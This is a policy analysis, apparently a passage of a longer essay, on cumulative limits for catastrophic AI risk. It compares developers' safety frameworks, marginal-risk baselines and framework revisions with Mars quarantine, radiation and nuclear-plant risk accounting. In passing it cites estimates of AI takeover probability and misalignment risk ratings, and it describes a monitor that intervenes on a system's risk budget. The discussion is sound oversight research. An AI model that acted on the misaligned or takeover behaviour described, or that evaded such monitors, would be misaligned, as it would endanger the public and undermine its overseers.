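The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes the usual design. The first threshold identifies capabilities that could enable extreme harm, such as helping an unskilled person make a chemical weapon. A model that crosses it needs safeguards, and a second threshold determines whether those safeguards are good enough for the developer to release the model or train it further. Both thresholds concern only the model under review, so each release is tested separately.

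OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In one use of the framework, described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tested a forthcoming model called Astra and announced in August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

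The Frontier Model Forum reports that estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering, so these assessments would provide few figures for a ledger of cumulative risk.

Anthropic comes closer to a combined total. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Unlike a per-release test, this combines the risks of several models, but it doesn't combine the risks of successive periods. The next report need not cover a model that Anthropic withdraws before the chosen date.

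Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August 2026 report raised the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Nobody can add up these ratings without knowing what probability each one stands for. If "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every six months, ten such reports in a row imply a total risk of about 1%, but if it means a 1% chance, the total is about 9.6%.

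METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, has also questioned the ratings. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

Anthropic's reports do address the past in other ways. The policy requires the company to describe any important departures from its earlier safety practices, and to revisit decisions to use certain models internally between reports. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company reassessed its past risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its safety filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. Under a cumulative risk limit, a developer would have to decide whether to count more past risk after such a discovery,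 which could leave less room for new models. Anthropic's system has no remaining risk allowance that such a correction could reduce.

Past releases can also count as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. In a ledger of cumulative risk, this evidence could justify adding less risk for the next model, but not subtracting the risk already recorded for earlier ones.

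*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes the main legal duties in Europe and California, which concern the frameworks themselves. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why each update changed them, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within thirty days. A developer can meet all these duties without adding up the risk from its successive models.

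### How a moving baseline forgives earlier releases

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline could be a world without modern AI, the developer's previous model, or the models already available. If it includes earlier AI models, each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose a developer's rules allow it to release any model that raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points. It releases one a year for ten years, each adds exactly 0.1 points, and all of them stay in use. Every release passes when compared with the models already available, but after the tenth, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 percentage point higher than in a world without AI. The chance that these models cause a catastrophe at some point in the ten years is about 5.4%. It would have been just under 1%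 if the danger from each model had ended after a year.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, warns that every new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. This can happen when developers measure a model's added risk against a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The paper's review of safety policies found that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use. The paper recommends that they name it and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

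A post-AI baseline leaves out more risk than the reset rule does. The reset rule leaves out survived risk, which can no longer harm anyone. A post-AI baseline also leaves out outstanding exposure, such as the danger that the first nine models in the example still pose when the developer assesses the tenth. Someone who cares only about future consequences also has reason to object to this, because the developer could switch off its older models but treats their danger as fixed by including them in the baseline.

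Nobody can recall published weights, so they are part of the world in which every later developer makes its choice. One careless publication can therefore lower the standard for everyone who uses a post-AI baseline.

### The case for marginal risk

Developers have a good reason to consider marginal risk, because it measures what a decision would change. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one may protect nobody while denying people its benefits. The forward-looking release test also uses marginal risk, since the hazard that matters is the one the release would add. And absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

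In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they are concerned about developers that use competitors' models as the baseline. They found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to such a baseline, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

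Some of these provisions broadened over time. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a provision in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a general statement in February 2025 that its safeguards might depend on what others did, then removed it in September but kept a narrower provision about security.

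Anthropic and OpenAI justified their provisions by arguing that weaker safeguards would add little risk if a competitor's model was already dangerous. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can establish this reliably. It would have to measure the other model's capabilities, confirm that its safeguards were weaker, and show that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Competitors keep many of their safeguards private, and developers already struggle to assess their own models.

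Even with perfect information, a second dangerous model may make things worse, because some risks grow with the number of users and people can combine two models with different strengths to do things that neither could do alone. As worded, Anthropic's 2024 provision could also count a model that a competitor is "on track" to build but has not yet built. Two companies could then each lower their safeguards because they expected the other to do so.

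Small allowances can also accumulate, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. If each developer in turn accepts a risk 5% higher than that of the most dangerous model available, the accepted risk rises by about 165% after twenty steps. OpenAI's provision partly guards against this, since the company promises to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to. If every company kept such a promise and judged its rivals correctly, none would release a model less protected than the worst one available. But many models could be nearly as poorly protected, and the total risk could still rise.

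Anthropic's current policy still allows the company to consider marginal risk, but with conditions. If marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, the company must describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. This promise makes a rising total risk easier to notice, but the policy sets no limit on that total.

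### A monthly cap that came from a total

The AI Futures Project's example of a cap on existential risk is 1% per company per month, a rate it derived from a total risk for a whole dangerous period. In its example, outside assessors expect companies working at full speed to take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% without regulation, and think regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

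Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. A total of 40% would require a rate of 0.94% per company-month, so "roughly 1%" is right.

Once a regulator adopts the rate, however, the rule no longer limits the total risk. The 18-month period assumes that companies work at full speed, but the policy is meant to slow them down. The Project thinks that regulation in the United States alone could add about a year. If the period lasted 30 months, the same 1% cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a cap of 0.57%. An official in month 25 who knew only the monthly rule would have no reason to tighten it, because it doesn't include the 24 months already survived.

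A monthly cap can also be stricter than a ledger. Suppose all three companies each incur only a 0.2% risk per month for the first year. Under a 40% ledger, each could then incur about 2.4% a month for the remaining six months. Under the monthly cap, each would still be limited to 1%, because risk left unused in the first year doesn't carry over.

That difference matters because the risk will probably vary over time. The Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, and would therefore set the maximum above the average. But if the maximum were 2% and companies used all of it throughout the 18 months, the total risk would be about 66%. A regulator who wants to allow for uneven risk without raising the total needs either a schedule of caps fixed in advance or a record of how much risk companies have already used.

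The Project offers these figures only as an illustration and is highly uncertain about them. It would also adjust the target as circumstances changed, for example by relaxing it if China sped up. This reason for relaxing the target concerns the future, as does a competitor's release under a marginal-risk provision, and a regulator could act on it whether the limit was monthly or cumulative.

Anthropic's recent proposals also focus on pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own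 improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can reduce the risk. A ledger is compatible with that view, since safer models would add less risk to the total. But a speed limit, like a monthly cap, does not limit the total risk that accumulates over time.

### A budget for risk at each instant

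*CENTRY* goes further in this direction by budgeting only for a system's current risk. It defines risk as expected harm over a stated period, and a monitor intervenes if the system's data, hardware or models exceed their share of the budget.

The formal objective in *CENTRY* looks similar to the mission-wide safety constraint that control engineers use. For every component j and each of the next T steps, it requires

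P(R_{t+k}^{(j)} ≤ B^{(j)} for all j and all k = 1, …, T | history up to t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is a component's risk, B is its budget, and δ is a small permitted chance of exceeding the budget. But a mission-wide constraint limits the chance that the system fails, while this one limits the chance that its estimated danger goes above a certain level. Suppose catastrophe is the only harm that matters, the budget allows a 0.1% chance of it per month, and a system sits exactly at that level for ten years. It never exceeds its budget, so it meets the objective perfectly, yet the chance of a catastrophe over the ten years is 11.3%.

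The monitor uses the whole record of the system's behavior to estimate how dangerous the system is now, so a strange response from last year could still raise today's estimate. Here, as in Anthropic's argument from experience with earlier models, history counts only as evidence about present risk.

### How developers have revised their limits

A cumulative limit on risk would have to stay in force across many model releases, but developers' safety frameworks have changed often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

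Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates the measures the company will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unless others do. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing specific safeguards in advance for future models was too rigid.

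Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Zhu examined how well developers disclose such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of those developers. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who was responsible for it, or what the developer would disclose. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

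Developers had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes, and for another 134 they named the commitment or general topic but not what had changed. Together, these make up 64% of the 392 changes. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to a companion document or a nonbinding section. Where an account existed, it failed to fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

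Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made 86 material changes by this count. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but did not fully identify 58 of the changes. One omission was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic was also the only developer that published marked-up copies showing every edit, which it did for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

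Zhu's percentages depend on some difficult judgments. Zhu designed the coding rules and was the only human to apply them. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. Replacing one coder with another moved the overall figures by only a few points. The unit of counting matters more. The share of changes that developers didn't fully identify is 64% when counted by commitment and 49% when counted by section. The study measures changes in wording, so it can't show that any model became more dangerous, and Zhu draws no conclusions about developers' motives.

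Individual revisions show how a limit can loosen. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, giving a doubling as an example. It later changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example, while saying it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without fixed dates, the baseline could come to include years in which AI was already speeding up research.

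### What past revisions suggest about a ledger

These revisions support the general worry that developers will argue for a new limit when the old one becomes inconvenient. They are weaker evidence that developers will use having survived past risks as the argument. Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite by citing competitors and the difficulty of specifying safeguards in advance, not by arguing that its earlier releases had turned out well. Permanently counting past risk toward the total would not have addressed either reason.

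Anthropic has also shown restraint under a looser policy. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best existing one. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic had no cumulative limit and had dropped its firmer commitment to pause nine months earlier. The pause rests on the company's judgment of its present safeguards, so a new judgment could end it.

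No developer is known to have used up a risk allowance, so there is no direct evidence of how well a ledger would work at that point. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone suggests that a single company would find a ledger particularly hard to keep to. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to resume after a pause once it had adequate safeguards. A company that had used up its allowance could not release another model with any appreciable risk, even with much better safeguards, while its competitors could carry on. The argument is therefore stronger against a ledger kept by one company than against the commitment Anthropic gave up, and much weaker against a ledger that covers every developer.

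A numerical total would at least be harder to weaken unnoticed. Readers would notice if a 1% allowance became 2%, but they might miss a change from "2020–2024 rates" to "historical rates". It would be easier to loosen the limit through the hazard estimates, since a new method that halved them would double the number of permitted releases without changing the allowance. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their commitments and its direction. For a ledger, that list would also have to include each change in how assessors estimate hazards, with the balance under both the old and new methods.

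## How other fields count past exposure

Other fields have worked with limits on repeated risk for decades. If a survived risk is over, we would expect those fields to count past exposure mainly when its harm may still appear or may have gone unnoticed, or when several parties have to divide one total. They would rarely count a danger that everyone knows has passed. Several well-documented systems fit this pattern, but US nuclear regulation contains a clear exception.

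### A shared ceiling for Mars

The closest precedent for a risk ledger is a system that space agencies once used to keep microbes from Earth off Mars. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) traces it to the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. It quotes COSPAR's 1964 warning that contamination would make the search for life on Mars much harder and "possibly even prevent for all time" a clear answer. By 1969, COSPAR had agreed that the probability of contaminating a planet should not exceed one in 1,000 over the whole "period of biological exploration", which it took to be the twenty years from 1968.

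This ceiling covered every mission by every country, and each spacefaring nation received a fraction of it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) describes how the United States managed its part. NASA's planetary quarantine officer used tentative plans for future missions to set a maximum probability of contamination for each, so that the whole program would stay within the limit. Engineers then decided how to meet it, for example by sterilizing a lander. One early forecast assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. If the agencies had divided the ceiling evenly among these 90 missions, each would have been allowed a contamination probability of about one in 90,000.

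Neither the Council nor Harrison and North describe any refund for a mission that landed without apparent trouble. The planned missions' shares added up to the ceiling, so refunding one after each landing would have let the total exceed it. A refund would also have been premature, because microbes aboard a lander stay on Mars and nobody could search the planet to check whether any had escaped and multiplied.

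Harrison and North were mainly concerned that the agencies were adding up the risk wrongly. The standard formula multiplied the expected number of microbes released by the chance that a given microbe would survive and spread. That treats each microbe's fate as independent, but scientists were unsure about each microbe largely because they were unsure about Mars. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that Mars suits every microbe from Earth, and that otherwise it kills them all. Releasing a thousand microbes is then no more dangerous than releasing one, but the formula gives a risk a thousand times higher.

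The same problem arises with whole missions. If ten landers are each certain to release a microbe, adding their separate risks of one in 10,000 gives one in 1,000, which uses up the ceiling. The true total is still one in 10,000, because if the first lander does no harm, microbes must be unable to grow on Mars and the other nine landers are harmless too. Someone who records each lander's risk in light of earlier outcomes would enter one in 10,000 for the first and zero for the rest, and would not erase the first entry once that lander proved harmless. AI releases could share a cause of danger in the same way, for example if they all depended on one safety method that either works or doesn't.

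### Why COSPAR dropped the ceiling

The full calculation for a mission was

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g,

where P_c is the probability of contamination, N₀ the number of microbes on the spacecraft before cleaning and R the fraction left afterwards. The next three factors are the chances that a microbe survives the flight, that the craft hits the surface and that the microbe gets out. The last, P_g, is the chance that it then grows on Mars.

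Engineers could base most of these factors on tests or crash data, but they had almost no scientific basis for P_g. The National Research Council reports that estimates of it made between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times lower lets a spacecraft carry ten times as many microbes, so the ceiling of one in 1,000 did little to constrain anyone who could choose the estimate. In 1978, after two Viking landers had studied Mars, an expert committee "reluctantly" recommended a figure below 10⁻¹⁰ for most of the planet's surface, because the rules required a number.

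COSPAR gave up the ceiling as its central rule in 1984 and adopted categories based on a mission's destination and type. Under the 1990s version, a lander not looking for life may carry up to about 300,000 bacterial spores, the level on the Viking landers before sterilization. A lander looking for life generally may carry no more than about 30. Each mission now has to meet its own requirements, regardless of how much of the ceiling earlier missions used.

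The time limits also start again with each mission. An orbiter that hasn't met the cleanliness standard must, among other things, have a 95% chance of staying in orbit from 20 to 50 years after launch. If ten such orbiters each had an independent 5% chance of coming down in that period, the chance of at least one coming down would be about 40%.

COSPAR made the change because nobody could estimate the probabilities well, not because the risk from earlier missions had passed. The experts who endorsed the new approach in 1992 still wanted landers cleaned, because microbes left by one mission could spoil a later mission's search for life. The difficulty of estimating probabilities is also the most serious practical objection to an AI ledger.

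### Doses that can still cause cancer

NASA limits an astronaut's career radiation dose from spaceflight to less than 600 millisieverts (mSv), according to its *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023). An astronaut who receives 250 mSv on each of two long missions has less than 100 mSv left, however healthy they are.

NASA relates its 600 mSv limit to the risk of dying from cancer caused by the radiation. Such a cancer can appear many years later, so an astronaut who returns safely may still have been harmed by the dose. The risk of dying in an explosion at launch ends once the launch is over, and it doesn't count toward the limit.

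The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) quotes NASA's earlier standard, which capped an astronaut's planned career exposure at a 3% risk of death from radiation-induced cancer, with 95% confidence. Women had lower dose limits and fewer chances to fly because estimates of that risk are higher for them. Axios' *NASA should change astronaut radiation limits, report says* (2021) explains that a single dose limit would give all astronauts an equal opportunity.

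The new unit also makes the account easier to keep. Under the old standard, new research on radiation and cancer could change how much of the 3% a past mission had used up. A dose in millisieverts is much more stable, and instruments on the spacecraft can measure the radiation directly. Someone keeping an AI ledger has no comparable instrument and would be recording something closer to the old 3%.

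Limits on exposures that cause latent harm don't always count lifetime exposure. The American Nuclear Society's *Deep Space* contrasts NASA's rule with the US limit of 50 mSv a year for nuclear workers. These workers start each year with the full 50 mSv, even though last year's dose can still cause cancer. Someone who received the maximum every year would reach 600 mSv in twelve years and 2,000 mSv in forty. The annual limit bounds a worker's total exposure only because careers end, whereas a series of AI releases could go on indefinitely.

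### Lasting changes to a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a nuclear plant's owner may make changes that slightly increase risk, such as testing some equipment less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out one way to judge these changes. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core.

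The NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million a year as very small and will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must show that the total is below one in 10,000 a year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. It has a second set of limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early. All these boundaries are approximate, and owners may propose other methods.

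Under the guide, owners should consider each change in light of earlier ones, and report the effect of any approved or pending change that the plant's risk model doesn't yet include. Without this tracking, an owner could make ten "very small" changes that each add 0.9 in a million, and raise the yearly frequency by 9 in a million. The NRC also says that tracking helps its staff monitor trends and helps show that an owner uses risk analysis to make the plant safer as well as to justify more risk.

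The owner, though, carries forward only a lasting change in the plant's yearly risk. Suppose a change adds 5 in a million a year. After ten safe years, the plant has run an extra risk of about 50 in a million, but the added risk in the model is still 5 in a million a year. If the owner then reverses the change, the added risk returns to zero and the ten years have no further effect. Similarly, a plant that has operated for forty years with a yearly core damage risk of one in 10,000 has survived a 0.4% chance of core damage, and this doesn't reduce the risk it is allowed to run in the forty-first year.

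An AI developer would get the same result by measuring all its current models against a pre-AI baseline. This would count the full current risk from old models still in use, but not the risk they posed in earlier years.

### Repairs that are already over

Another NRC program does count risk that has passed. When a safety component fails, the plant's operating rules give the operator a fixed time, such as seven days, to repair it before shutting down the reactor or taking other action. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* describes how the operator can instead calculate a longer deadline, of up to 30 days, from the risk of running without the component. The extra probability of core damage during one repair must not exceed one in 100,000.

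Once a nuclear plant's broken component works again, it no longer adds to the plant's risk, and the operator knows that the core is undamaged. The operator must still periodically assess the risk it ran by going past the original repair deadlines and show that the total is less than one in 100,000 a year.

Suppose running without a certain component adds 1.2 in 10,000 a year to the core damage frequency, and the repair takes 30 days. The 23 days after the original deadline carry a risk of about 7.6 in a million. One such repair a year is acceptable, but two add up to about 15 in a million, which is over the limit even though each repair met its own deadline and ended safely.

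A draft guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, lists this running total as one of the two main differences from the method that plants already used for maintenance. Simpler controls are based only on current risk. In an example from the Electric Power Research Institute's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), a plant goes into the "red" when its current risk reaches 20 times the normal level, so it can leave the red as soon as the repair is done. Cumulative risk, by contrast, adds up the extra risk over time.

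The NRC most likely does this to control how much danger the longer deadlines add in a typical year. Each repair ends, but the practice of extending deadlines continues, and past repairs are good evidence of how much risk the practice adds. gjm reasoned the same way about parties during the pandemic. Because the limit is a yearly rate, a plant doesn't use up a fixed lifetime allowance.

The NRC also looks back at past risk when it assesses mistakes. Its guidance (NRC, 2026) covers cases in which an operator underestimated the risk of a plant's condition, either because it never assessed the condition or because it left out precautions it should have taken. Inspectors grade these cases by the "risk deficit", roughly the part of the risk that the operator missed, whether or not an accident followed. An operator who assessed the same risk correctly and took the right precautions would have no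 deficit, so the grade penalizes poor judgment rather than survived risk as such.

### Launches and software outages

The US government applies a test very close to a per-release test to rocket launches. Under the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, part of the federal regulations, an operator may launch only if that launch's risks to the public meet set criteria. The main measure is the expected number of casualties, meaning the average number of people who would be hurt per launch if the same launch took place many times. PolicyRisk, a website on regulation, gives the current limit as one in 10,000 per launch.

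The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used the same figure in an earlier version of the rule, which added together the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016, the FAA also decided to give the launch and reentry of a single mission separate "risk budgets".

The risk taken in a safe launch does not count toward the next one. An operator could fly 1,000 times at the limit, for a total of 0.1 expected casualties, and the next launch would face the same test as the first. The criteria include no annual total. Analysts could calculate one, since they already express some public dangers per year. The space-safety text *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* does this for deaths from lightning.

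This fits the hypothesis, because falling debris either hits someone or it doesn't, and the operator soon finds out. The rule less clearly serves people who live near a busy launch site. They face the risk of every launch, and a limit on each one doesn't stop their total risk from rising as flights increase.

Software teams often count only failures. A team that aims to keep a service working 99.9% of the time has an "error budget" of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Outages use up the budget, and once it is gone the team typically stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. A risky update that causes no outage uses none of the budget. Many teams measure over a rolling period, so outages eventually stop counting against the budget.

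This works because outages are common and people recover from them. If a team's updates are riskier than it thought, its budget will soon shrink and it will have to slow down. An AI developer that deducted from its risk budget only after a catastrophe would never get that warning, because the first deduction would come too late to change anything.

### Where the hypothesis fails

| System | Can past exposure still do harm? | Do several parties divide one total? | Does it count after a safe outcome? |
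|---|---|---|---|
| Mars ceiling, before 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Mars missions since 1984 | Yes | No | No |
| Astronaut's career dose | Yes | No | Yes, for the whole career |
| Nuclear worker's annual dose | Yes | No | Only until the year ends |
| Lasting change to a reactor | Only while the change remains | No | The change counts, but past years don't |
| Extended repair at a reactor | No | No | Yes, towards a yearly rate |
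| Rocket launch | No | No | No |
| Software update | Rarely | Sometimes | No, only outages count |

The extended repairs contradict the hypothesis, since the operator counts a danger that it knows has passed. Nuclear work and recent Mars missions are exceptions in the other direction, because both leave behind exposure that could still do harm, yet the rules include no permanent total for either. The original Mars ceiling fits the hypothesis but can't show which part of it is right, because the harm was hard to observe and several nations also shared the total.

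Whether a regulator counts past exposure seems to depend partly on what the limit is for. NASA wants to protect each person's long-term health, so it adds up exposure over a lifetime. The NRC wants to keep a plant's yearly risk low, so it counts past repairs towards a yearly figure. It also matters whether the regulator has a usable unit of measurement. NASA can measure radiation, while COSPAR could not find a credible figure for the growth of microbes on Mars.

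None of these systems permanently counts a known, closed risk against a fixed total, as an AI ledger would do with a survived release. A published model that could still cause a catastrophe is more like an astronaut's radiation dose. The lack of a precedent is only weak evidence against a ledger, because eight cases are a small sample and in most of them a failure would leave a regulator who could learn from it and tighten the rules.

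Of the eight, only the Mars ceiling was designed to prevent a single irreversible loss over a whole series of attempts, and it set one total for the series in advance. It also had an end date. COSPAR expected exploration to last about twenty years, by which time scientists would have finished looking for life on Mars, so the quarantine officer could divide the total among a roughly known number of missions. Nobody knows how many AI models developers will want to release, or when the danger from new ones will end, so whoever sets an AI ledger's allowance would have to choose its size without knowing how long it must last.
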